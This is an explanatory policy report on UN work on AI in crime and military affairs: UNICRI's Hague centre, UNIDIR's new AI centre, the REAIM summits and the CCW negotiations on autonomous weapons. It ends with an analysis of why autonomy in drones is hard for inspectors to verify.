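There is a strong case for using AI here, because a single seized computer can hold hundreds of thousands of images, and opening them one by one is slow and may harm the investigator psychologically. Software can pick out the files most likely to show abuse and group those that show the same child or room. It can also help with a newer problem, distinguishing photographs of real children who need rescue from AI-generated images.

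At a two-day course in Bucharest in October 2025, for example, officers from 12 countries and territories, from Portugal to Cyprus, practised detecting deepfakes (fabricated or altered recordings), identifying victims and suspects from digital traces, and analysing data for online investigations. They also had sessions on human rights and on keeping evidence reliable. The European Council of Police Unions (CESP) organised the course with UNICRI and the UAE ministry. Its *UNICRI Training AI for Safer Children* says the Global Hub offered more than 100 AI tools at the time and had engaged over 1,200 investigators from 123 countries.

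The training reached many countries, but only about ten investigators per country. The number has probably grown since, because the courses have continued. In May 2026, UNICRI reported training officers from Madagascar and 16 other countries, again with the UAE ministry's support. It had earlier held courses in the Philippines and Argentina.

### Studies of misuse, and the missing robots

The centre also studies how criminals and terrorists might use AI. In 2020 it published a study of criminal uses with Europol, the EU's police agency, and the security company Trend Micro. A 2021 study with the UN's counter-terrorism office found no clear evidence that terrorist groups were using AI directly, but warned that they probably would. That finding predates ChatGPT and does not describe the situation in 2026. UNICRI has since studied generative AI, including its use to produce images of child abuse.

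In other, smaller projects, the centre has trained judges in Qatar and worked with OpenAI on AI literacy, and UNICRI publishes material that explains AI to children and their parents.

Very little of the centre's work concerns robots. Robotics is not among the eight priority areas UNICRI lists for the centre, which include deepfakes, facial recognition, cybersecurity, counter-terrorism and prison management. An early report with INTERPOL, published in 2019, covered police robots and drones. Today the word "robotics" appears mainly in the centre's name and in general statements about building trust in the technology.

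The omission is odd, because police robots raise criminal justice questions. In July 2016, less than three months before Smith announced the centre, police in Dallas killed a gunman with an explosive carried by a bomb-disposal robot. An officer controlled the robot throughout, so it was not an autonomous weapon. But police forces need rules on when a machine may use force, and UNICRI itself mentions "the autonomous use of force" as a concern. A UN centre for crime, AI and robotics would be a natural place to draft them.

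### Counting courses and measuring results

UNICRI's *Briefing by the Acting Director* (2025) lists 112 training and advisory activities over two years, which reached almost 6,000 practitioners, and more than 30 published reports. These figures cover the whole institute, including its work on counter-terrorism and recovering stolen assets, so the Hague centre accounts for only part of them.

These figures also measure only output. They show that UNICRI held courses and that people came, but not whether the courses made any difference. Better evidence for AI for Safer Children would compare how many victims investigators identified before and after training, ideally alongside results from similar units that had not yet taken the course. For the toolkit, it would help to know how many police forces changed or abandoned a purchase after filling in the questionnaires. Collecting both kinds of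 evidence is feasible, though police may be reluctant to share the data.

The IAEA also publishes such counts, but it draws conclusions about individual countries too, and later events can show whether those conclusions were right. A training office makes few claims that anyone could test this way.

UNICRI has had an evaluation unit since 2012. According to *United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute*, published by UNEG, the UN's network of evaluation offices, the unit carries out independent evaluations and helps project managers assess their own work. It reports directly to UNICRI's director, which gives it some independence from the managers whose projects it examines. It has much less independence from the institute itself, because the director has to persuade donors that the projects are worth funding. The Board of Trustees also evaluates projects, and its members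 who serve in a personal capacity have less at stake. A donor deciding whether to renew a large grant would still have good reason to commission an outside evaluator.

### What the centre cannot do

The centre cannot make rules. It can recommend that police limit their use of facial recognition, but a recommendation binds a police force only if a national law or the force's chief adopts it. The centre also cannot enter a police station or a software company to see what a system does, because no treaty gives it a right of entry like the OPCW's.

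The centre also receives no compulsory declarations from police forces about the AI systems they use, or from companies about the ones they sell. Its information therefore comes from published research and from people who choose to cooperate. The forces with the most to hide are probably not among those that volunteer for a course on responsible AI.

The centre's mandate does not cover the weapons of armed forces. It can study a gang's use of a gun mounted on a drone as a crime, but an army's use of the same weapon is a matter for the UN's disarmament bodies in Geneva. Although this division is reasonable in principle, criminals and armies can use the same technology, so an office that studies only criminal use will miss part of what is happening.

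A government therefore cannot cite the Hague centre as evidence that the UN already supervises AI in security. This is not a failure on the centre's part, because it was not designed as an inspectorate.

### Who pays, and what the money buys

UNICRI depends entirely on voluntary contributions, and UNICRI's *Partners and Donors* describes its resources as "always insufficient" for the requests it receives.

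Each of the centre's main known backers had its own interest in supporting it. The Netherlands and The Hague gained another international office. The EU, which paid for the toolkit, regulates police use of AI in its member states. The UAE's interior ministry, the partner in AI for Safer Children, is in charge of police. None of these interests is improper, and the work cannot happen without government funding.

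Donors can influence an office like this by choosing which projects to fund, without altering any report. Child protection attracts money easily because hardly any government opposes it. A study of how police use AI to track protesters would be just as relevant to the rule of law, but the interior ministries best placed to pay for it would have the least reason to do so. When a project depends on one partner, the centre also risks losing support for it by criticising that partner.

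The UAE is the most difficult case. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International have long accused its authorities of spying on critics and jailing them. The best-known example is Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist whose phone was targeted with spyware in 2016 and who has been in prison since 2017. The accusations concern the Emirati government and do not show that the centre has done anything wrong. But software that matches a child's face across thousands of images can also match a protester's, and officers who learn to trace anonymous abusers online gain skills that could help trace anonymous dissidents.

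The centre and many rights groups disagree about facial recognition. In 2021 Amnesty International, Access Now and many other organisations called for a worldwide ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. The centre instead worked with the World Economic Forum, INTERPOL and the Dutch police to write limits on using the technology in criminal investigations. Supporters of limits argue that police in many countries already have the software and will not give it up, so rules are better than none. Opponents reply that a UN-backed framework makes the technology respectable while leaving police free to ignore the limits.

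These positions conflict less than they seem to, because searching for one suspect's face in a database is different from scanning everyone in a public square. A government could allow the first under strict rules and ban the second. The remaining disagreement is about whether police can be trusted to follow the limits without outside checks. The centre's approach works only if they do, and the centre cannot find out whether they do.

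The Centre's safeguards are those available to an advisory body. The toolkit includes human rights principles, the courses include ethics sessions, and UNICRI openly names privacy violations and biased algorithms among the dangers of police AI. The seven trustees who serve in a personal capacity do not represent governments, and neither the Netherlands nor the UAE has a reserved seat on the board, though Italy does. These arrangements give the institute some protection against donors that want to dictate its findings, but little against donors that decline to fund work on awkward questions.

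### The proposed merger with the UN Office on Drugs and Crime

UNICRI may not remain a separate institute. In March 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres launched the UN80 Initiative to simplify the UN system as its funding shrank. *Shifting Paradigms*, a September 2025 report under the initiative, proposed moving UNICRI into the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) in Vienna so that its experts would belong to a global network. The *UN80 Initiative Progress Report* repeated the proposal in May 2026 as part of a wider consolidation of training and research bodies. Both reports include a commitment to keep UNICRI's research independent.

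There is a reasonable case for the merger. UNODC serves the UN treaties on drugs, organised crime and corruption and advises governments on carrying them out, so the two organisations overlap. *Wind of Change* (Tennant, 2026), a policy brief from the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, counts 79 UN bodies with some role in organised crime and finds no overall strategy among them. UNODC is also becoming the secretariat of the new UN Convention against Cybercrime, where the Hague centre's knowledge of deepfakes and online abuse would be useful.

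Money is a weaker argument for the merger, which would move the centre from a parent funded entirely by donations to one funded almost entirely by them. CND Blog's *Informal NGO Dialogue with the Acting UNODC Executive Director* (2026) records that UNODC described itself as "95% donor-funded" at a March 2026 meeting between its acting head, John Brandolino, and non-governmental organisations. Tennant also reports cuts of $130 million at UNODC for 2026–27 and a gap of about six months without a permanent executive director, until Monica Kathina Juma of Kenya was due to take over in May 2026. UNODC told the March meeting, however, that the loss of donor money had not yet been as critical for it as for some other UN agencies.

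A larger organisation might still give the centre some protection, because it has more donors and can better survive the loss of one. But the centre would have to compete with UNODC's existing programmes for staff and attention.

A separate board and a guaranteed right to publish would protect research independence inside UNODC better than a general assurance. At present UNICRI's own board approves its research programme. If UNODC's management took over that decision, researchers would need permission from an office that depends on governments' cooperation every day. Tennant mentions that some in the secretariat regarded the Global Initiative's critical report on the UN organised crime convention as controversial. Tennant works for the Global Initiative, so this is one side's account, but it illustrates the kind of pressure that researchers inside UNODC might face.

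Member states will decide. ECOSOC adopted UNICRI's statute and would presumably have to amend or replace it. Guterres wrote in May 2026 that work on combining the training and research bodies was well advanced, but that progress on structural changes in general had been "arduous". On 3 September the General Assembly endorsed one part of the plan, the merger of the UN System Staff College (UNSSC) into the UN Institute for Training and Research, with a target date of 1 January 2027, according to UNSSC's *General Assembly adopts resolution endorsing merger* (2026).

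UNICRI's own merger had apparently not reached that stage by early December 2026. On 30 September the institute presented a study of global crime trends under its own name at the UN crime congress in Abu Dhabi (allAfrica, 2026). It is also advertising a master's course that runs until November 2027, although UNODC could take over the teaching if the merger happens first.

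## The UN disarmament institute's AI centre in Geneva

The Hague centre's mandate does not cover armed forces. Another UN research body, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva, studies their use of AI, and it opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in June 2026. The new centre does research, runs courses and convenes meetings. It has no power over armies, just as the Hague centre has none over police forces. The United States and Russia both oppose binding UN rules on military AI.

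### An autonomous institute for disarmament

UNIDIR began work in 1980, and the General Assembly approved its statute in 1984. Article I establishes it as an autonomous institution within the UN to do independent research on disarmament and international security. Its trustees approve the work programme and the budget, but it can publish without any government's approval.

The trustees also advise the UN Secretary-General on disarmament. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) shows that they include the heads of research institutes in Moscow and Stockholm, an analyst at a Washington think tank and a former EU foreign policy chief. A retired Indian ambassador chairs the group. This mix makes it hard for any single government to steer the research.

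UNIDIR handles military AI because the General Assembly created it to study disarmament. UNICRI works on crime, and the Office for Disarmament Affairs, a department of the UN Secretariat, organises governments' disarmament meetings and supports treaties. The UN's newer AI bodies, its scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, deal only with non-military uses (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026).

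### A new centre for existing work

UNIDIR launched the centre on 17 June 2026 and co-hosted a briefing with Switzerland and Pakistan that morning, according to UNIDIR (2026). In UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026), the institute's director, Robin Geiss, says that plenty of people are working on rules for AI, but in separate communities such as arms control, human rights and development. Geiss wants these efforts better coordinated and does not propose a single set of rules.

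The centre covers military command, autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation, peacekeeping and weapons of mass destruction. Its early research subjects include AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The centre is also preparing guidance for governments that want a national strategy on AI in defence. UNIDIR found that only a handful of national strategy documents have a section on security and defence.

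Much of this work is older than the centre. In November 2026, UNIDIR's website listed four parts: an annual conference; the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics; a framework for industry; and an online portal mapping national policies (UNIDIR, 2026). All four had started before June. According to Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation*, UNIDIR set up the roundtable in 2024 in partnership with Microsoft.

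The conference first met in March 2025, with more than 500 people in Geneva and another 6,000 online, which made it UNIDIR's best-attended event. The second took place on 18 and 19 June 2026, directly after the launch. UNIDIR also runs a yearly Women in AI Fellowship in Geneva, which teaches women diplomats about AI and related law and policy. The fellowship received more than 250 applications from 90 states in 2025, according to the institute's annual report (United Nations, 2026).

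The launch therefore mainly brought existing projects into a permanent centre. The centre's page lists eight staff members besides Geiss. UNIDIR announced an event in November to review the first six months, but that is too short for courses and guidelines to have changed what armies do.

### The forum and its three tasks

The centre's main addition since its launch is a forum, which UNIDIR planned to open in New York on 22 October 2026, again with Switzerland and Pakistan. Governments, companies, universities and civil society groups can join as institutions to exchange views, but they take no binding decisions. WAM (2026), the UAE's state news agency, reported that the forum would work on industry conduct, a shared vocabulary and the misuse of AI by armed groups.

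The vocabulary, which UNIDIR calls an AI security lexicon, is meant to settle what people mean by words such as "autonomy", "safety" and "security". Engineers usually use "safety" for protection from accidents and "security" for protection from deliberate attack, but Spanish, Russian and Chinese each commonly use one word for both. Two delegations could therefore agree on a sentence about "safe" military AI and understand it differently. But a lexicon cannot help when governments keep a term vague on purpose because a clear definition would restrict their own weapons.

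The centre's work on armed groups overlaps with the Hague centre's. Geiss says such groups already use AI to plan and carry out operations and organise supplies. The police may treat a group as a terrorist organisation while the army treats it as an enemy force, so both UN centres have a reason to study it.

How the forum will work in practice is less clear. *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News, calls Geiss "vague" about what the forum would do. It also describes the work on industry and on armed groups as separate initiatives of the centre, whereas WAM assigns both to the forum.

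### Voluntary guidelines for companies

Companies make many of the decisions that determine how a military AI system behaves, well before soldiers use it. UNIDIR and the UN human rights office are therefore developing a Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour. In February 2026, UNIDIR (2026) announced the launch of the framework, which it described as a practical set of guidelines. But UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* still describes what the framework "will be" and invites companies to help write it.

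There is no final list of duties yet, but UNIDIR has named the decisions that matter to it: system design, data handling, testing, and support after delivery. At a hypothetical company that makes software for spotting military vehicles in drone footage, the designers decide whether the screen shows an operator how uncertain each identification is. They also choose the training images, and if nearly all of these come from deserts, the software may mistake a tractor in a muddy field for a tank. The company decides how closely its tests resemble the battlefield and whether to tell the buyer about failures. After delivery, an update can change how a system that the army has already approved behaves.

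UNIDIR is building on the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these principles, companies should look for harm they may cause, act to prevent it, and account for what they have done.

UNIDIR will not be able to penalise companies that ignore the finished framework, and helping to write it does not commit a company to anything. UNIDIR names Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation as contributors and says that others preferred not to be listed publicly. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which arms suppliers influenced the text or later compare those suppliers' conduct with it.

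Governments could enforce the guidelines by copying the testing requirements into defence contracts, so that a supplier that skipped the tests would be in breach. But a company that follows voluntary guidelines risks losing business if its largest customer dislikes them. In early 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop certain limits on military use of its models. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the Pentagon reached a replacement deal with OpenAI the same day. Luke Barnes, a researcher at New York University, warned that rewarding the first company to cross an ethical line "starts a race to the bottom".

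Voluntary principles sometimes become law. In 2017 France began to require its largest companies to publish and carry out plans for preventing human rights abuses, including by their suppliers, an idea similar to the UN's 2011 principles. *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), by the campaign group Privacy International, argues that human rights law is already binding throughout the life of an AI system, in war as well as in peace. On that view, a voluntary text could do harm if it led companies to think their existing legal duties were optional.

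### Summits outside the UN

UNIDIR also supports governments' talks on military AI. The longest-running talks are about autonomous weapons. Wider talks, which also cover software that only advises commanders, began outside the UN in 2023, when the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). UNIDIR has advised each host government and held regional consultations for the summits, including two in Kenya.

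The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. It had 1,200 participants and more than 80 delegations, according to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*. Governments that signed its outcome document affirmed that military AI needs human oversight and pledged to assess risks, test systems thoroughly and be open about how they use AI to make decisions in conflict.

Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* reports that fewer than half of the countries present signed the document, although it was not binding. The 35 signatories included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China did not sign. Both had endorsed the first summit's call to action in 2023, and the United States had also endorsed the second summit's document in 2024. The summits have therefore lost the endorsement of the two leading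 AI powers as their texts have become more detailed. The next summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027.

### Resolutions and the first UN exchanges

The Netherlands and South Korea also brought the subject to the General Assembly. In December 2024 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. Only 31 states replied, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons, and Bruun and colleagues infer that governments had less developed positions on the wider subject. In a June 2025 report, Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a dedicated UN process open to all states and urged nuclear powers to agree that only humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

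A second resolution, on 1 December 2025, called a three-day meeting in Geneva. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. The United States had supported the 2024 resolution but objected to what it called an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance in this one, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

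Governments were more divided over nuclear weapons. The Assembly also demanded human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, but only by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. Their votes show how little these governments want the Assembly to instruct them on nuclear matters. The votes do not show that they want machines to launch missiles, since the three Western powers had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control.

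The Geneva meeting, held from 15 to 17 June 2026, was the first of its kind under UN auspices. The United States did not attend. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that participants discussed systems already in use, such as the Maven Smart System, which helped American forces identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Many warned that faster decisions leave commanders less time to notice an error. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia rejected any binding measure, and participants agreed on little except that more talks would be useful.

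In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) think the exchanges could lead to a single, permanent forum for all states. They expect difficulty because so many separate initiatives exist and the great powers are reluctant to make rules together. When the Assembly's disarmament committee debated military AI in the autumn, the United States said that the UN was the wrong place to discuss superintelligence in the military domain, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

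### Who pays for UNIDIR

UNIDIR depends almost entirely on voluntary contributions. In 2025 it had 44 donors, including all five permanent members of the Security Council for the fourth year running. The amounts differ greatly, as a selection from the annual report shows.

| Donor | 2025 (US dollars) | January–March 2026 (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 2,026,287 | 3,222,514 |
| Germany | 1,966,585 | 345,000 |
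| United Kingdom | 388,085 | 191,436 |
| Microsoft | 250,000 | 30,000 |
| France | 201,266 | none |
| United States | 149,589 | 100,000 |
| Russia | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| China | 20,000 | none |

The Security Council's five permanent members together gave UNIDIR about $859,000 in 2025, less than 8 percent of its voluntary contributions, and UNIDIR refunded almost $300,000 to the United States that year. Their support matters politically because it makes the institute harder to dismiss as the tool of one bloc. For money, UNIDIR depends much more on the EU and Germany, which supplied over a third of the contributions.

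Microsoft gave UNIDIR $250,000 in 2025, slightly more than the United States and Russia combined, but only about 2 percent of the institute's income. It also contributes to the guidelines for industry and sells cloud computing to the US military. UNIDIR needs companies' knowledge to write guidelines that engineers can follow, but Microsoft is helping to write guidelines it will be subject to, and to fund the institute responsible for them. Publishing the drafts with each contributor's comments would let others see whether Microsoft's involvement affected the guidelines.

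In 2025, donors tied 44 percent of their money to specific purposes and 49 percent to particular programmes, leaving UNIDIR 7 percent to spend as it chose. Unlike UNICRI, the institute also receives a subsidy from assessed dues through the UN's regular budget. This was about $786,000 in 2025 and paid for the director, one other senior official and a few events. After a 20 percent cut for 2026, the subsidy no longer covers the two salaries.

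UNIDIR's total revenue fell from $14.3 million in 2024 to $12.7 million in 2025, and the institute spent reserves to keep up its work. Income has since recovered, reaching $13.2 million from 36 donors by mid-2026, compared with $7.8 million from 21 donors in 2025. The trustees attributed the increase to rising demand for the institute's work.

### Closer ties with the Office for Disarmament Affairs

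The UN80 Initiative, under which UNICRI may move into UNODC, also includes a plan for UNIDIR. In September 2025 Guterres proposed to consolidate the institute into the Office for Disarmament Affairs and promised to respect its research independence fully. The two organisations formed a task force in January 2026, which proposed a milder plan. They would plan research and policy work together, operate more efficiently and strengthen their public communications. Pilot projects would run in 2026 and 2027, followed by a "more integrated model" from 2028. The trustees endorsed this in June, after stressing that UNIDIR had to keep the autonomy set out in Article I of its statute.

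UNIDIR's position looks safer than UNICRI's, since the plan can go ahead under the existing statute. The danger lies in joint planning with the Office for Disarmament Affairs, which has to stay on good terms with every delegation and whose task after the June exchanges was to write a purely factual summary. Researchers have to be free to write that a government's argument is wrong. If UNIDIR and the office choose subjects together, they may put off a study that would annoy a government during a negotiation, even if no one censors the research. But researchers who know early what diplomats are about to discuss can have work ready in time. Much depends on what "integrated" comes to mean in 2028, which the trustees' report does not define.

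### What research and training can change

UNIDIR has had some influence in older fields of arms control. It advised the experts who reviewed the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments voluntarily report their arms imports and exports. According to UNIDIR's annual report, its research on small, uncrewed armed boats led to a proposal to widen the register's scope. Twenty-one states have also used UNIDIR's method to assess how well they manage their weapons and ammunition, and Somalia applied it region by region to prepare a national strategy.

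These are UNIDIR's own examples, and a proposal or an assessment does not by itself make an arsenal safer. But outsiders can check whether governments amended the register or adopted the strategy. In both cases, governments also wanted the help. A state that cannot account for its own ammunition gains from a better inventory, whatever its neighbours do. With military AI, by contrast, a government may fear that testing and restraint will slow it down while a rival goes ahead.

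The United States and Russia have been more willing to support UNIDIR's research than to accept rules. Each gave the institute $100,000 in early 2026. In June the United States stayed away from the exchanges in Geneva, and Russia attended but refused any binding measure. Their donations are therefore weak evidence of whether they would accept limits on their own forces.

UNIDIR's best opportunity may be to help governments prepare for AI accidents. Its trustees expect measures on new military technologies to remain voluntary for now, and mention incident notices and emergency lines between governments. UNIDIR has helped run an exercise in which more than 130 officials from some 80 states practised using a UN directory of contacts for cyber incidents. Governments could rehearse an AI accident in the same way, such as a drone's software failing near a border and leaving the neighbouring country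 minutes to decide whether it is under attack. The United States proposed an AI safety hotline with China in September 2026, but a line between two capitals would not help most of the other countries buying such drones.

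## The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. On 21 November 2026 the governments agreed to spend two years developing international rules for these weapons, but they did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. Their draft provisions so far include no inspections and no agency to carry them out.

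### Talks under a consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its five protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as lasers designed to blind. The parties decided in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held expert meetings from 2014 to 2016. They then set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

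The CCW decides by consensus, so any one party can block a decision. Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (2025) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the main states that have used this rule to block treaty negotiations. The parties hold a review conference every five years. At the 2021 conference, they agreed only to keep talking, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021).

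In late 2023 the parties gave the group three years to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Delegates could therefore draft provisions before deciding whether to put them in a treaty or a mere declaration. The longer mandate also helped. A former member of the US delegation explains in Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* that under the earlier one-year mandates, the group lost anything it had not agreed by the final night and largely started again the next year.

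No single state can block a resolution in the UN General Assembly. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and a second a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the second, but it did not mandate treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, opposed them. In 2025, 156 states backed a third resolution, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025). It left the matter with the CCW, where one state can block agreement, and called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing their draft "with a view to future negotiations".

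### The decision of 21 November 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus in early September 2026. By then 76 states supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, more than half of its membership.

The main military powers wanted a looser approach. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should decide how humans control these weapons, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. China supported developing rules within the CCW under a mandate that all could accept. India asked for more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology. Austria replied, in effect,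 that the group had deliberated for ten years and that further deliberation would settle nothing.

In a working paper of 4 November, the United States proposed five more years of work towards a nonbinding text, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti (2026), which summarised a Newsweek report. The United States argued that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons, that governments can update nonbinding rules faster as technology changes, and that a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the states that ratify it. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement and about a dozen against.

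The review conference opened on 16 November, and Russia held up the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. Delegates announced a compromise at 4:30 on Saturday morning, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). They will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, in wording quoted by WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, and the accord may be binding or optional.

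The compromise shortened the American timetable from five years to two and kept a treaty possible, but the consensus rule still applies. Opinio Juris' *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* (2026) pointed out before the conference that reluctant states could agree to negotiate a treaty and still block its adoption. These states also have a reason to keep the talks going, since the talks give them influence over any rules that might restrict their weapons.

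Supporters of a treaty have other routes. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of the parties can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol, and according to an article in Just Security, that majority probably exists already. Human Rights Watch has argued for leaving the CCW and writing a treaty among willing states. South Africa, South Korea and India warned in September against splitting the talks. A separate treaty would probably come sooner and have stronger terms, but the states with the most advanced weapons would be unlikely to join it.

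### What the draft would ban and restrict

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, dated 18 December 2025, contains the two tiers that later versions build on. It covers any weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a human has described the type of target in advance.

The first tier bans states from using any autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering, or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason. It also bans them from using one whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. A drone released over a city to hunt for "armed men", with no boundary or time limit, would probably fall under this second ban.

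Weapons in the second tier remain legal if they are used under "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Commanders should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, and its users should be able to switch it off in time or rely on it to disable itself. A person does not have to approve each attack. Most states wanted to require humans to always keep "meaningful" control, but the United States objected that governments interpret the phrase differently.

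Delegates cut a good deal from the text in September. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, dropped a paragraph on manufacturing, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations would not accept the word "shall", and the chair feared that "should" would weaken states' existing obligations. Human Rights Watch adds that the final version no longer refers to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript.

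The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, accepted the July 2026 draft as a basis for negotiation but found two large gaps in it. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The rule would exclude a bus carrying soldiers, for example, because the bus is a lawful target only while it carries them, and a drone's software may not detect that they have got off.

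The December draft leaves verification to each state, which amounts to self-assessment by the standard of the nuclear and chemical inspectorates. Governments would review their own weapons, train their own soldiers, and maintain "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents. They could exchange experience voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. The draft requires no declarations to other states and creates no standing body. The CCW has a support unit, but its job is to circulate documents and help run meetings.

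### Two drones that look the same

Suppose a factory makes two drones with the same camera, radio, small computer and explosive charge. Software on both searches the camera's picture for armoured vehicles and calculates how confident it is in each match. The first drone sends the picture to an operator and waits. The second does not. Reduced to one line each, their rules might be:

Drone A: attack if confidence is above 90 percent **and** the operator has approved.

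Drone B: attack if confidence is above 90 percent.

Only drone B is an autonomous weapon under the draft's definition. A technician can turn drone A into drone B by deleting one condition from the code and loading the new software, which might take a few minutes. The technician can also restore the condition before an inspector arrives. Weighing, photographing or X-raying the two drones would reveal no difference. Unlike enriching uranium, which leaves particles behind, deleting a line of code leaves no trace on the drone's body.

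An inspector also can't infer much from the presence of a capable computer, because drone A needs one too. Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine carry AI that takes control for the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). A human chooses the target, but jamming can cut the radio link near it, so the drone has to finish the attack alone. An army might also put both rules in every drone and let the crew choose between them. Whether the drone was an autonomous weapon would then depend on the setting the crew chose on the day of the attack.

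This may help explain why people who follow the subject closely disagree about whether such weapons are already in use, even though they could be describing the same drones. Experts cited by IBTimes UK saw no evidence of their use by November 2026, while activists told the Associated Press, in the report WFTV carried, that armies had already used them in a few cases.

### What each check could show

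A national weapons review is the most established check. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether the use of a new weapon would break international law. For drone A, a review could show which version of the software the lawyers examined and which tests they relied on, but not what the drones at the front are running. The December draft would have had states review changes that significantly affect how a weapon picks targets, which plainly includes deleting the approval step. But in September the United States and France listed the review of modified weapons among the questions the group had not settled. Since the army's own government conducts the review and rarely publishes it, other states learn little.

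Investigators could learn more about a particular attack from logs. A drone or its ground station would record what the camera saw, how the software classified it, and whether and when an operator approved the attack. With a genuine log, an investigator could tell A from B at once. But a drone that explodes destroys its own memory, and jamming can stop it from sending its records home. The army also keeps the surviving logs and may want to hide them, because an enemy could learn from them what its software can recognise. Cryptography can prove that nobody altered an entry after the drone made it, but it can't prove that an operator really approved, because the software could be written to enter "approved" every time. The deletion of traceability from the September text removed the most obvious place for a rule on logs.

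The most ambitious idea is to inspect the machine itself. In *AI Verification*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mittelsteadt (2021) proposed a way for inspectors to determine what a drone's software could command without reading all of it. Engineers would separate the weapon-release system from everything else. Inspectors could examine that system, the "verification zone", while navigation and other secret software stayed closed in "quarantine zones". They would then trace where an order to fire could come from. If it could come from a quarantine zone, they would have to assume that AI could give it. The drone would pass if the order could come only from a part they had examined and that part took orders from a human.

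Drone A could pass this inspection if its release system were built to obey only a coded command from the operator. Most weapons are not built this way, and Mittelsteadt conceded that their parts are often too interconnected to separate. The inspector would also have to examine the ground station, because a simple program there could approve every request without anyone looking at the picture.

Mittelsteadt's quicker alternative was to look for specialised AI chips. In 2021 it seemed likely that most systems using AI would soon contain them, but Mittelsteadt warned that ordinary processors might be enough for small drones. In this example, though, the chip test fails because it gives the same result for both drones.

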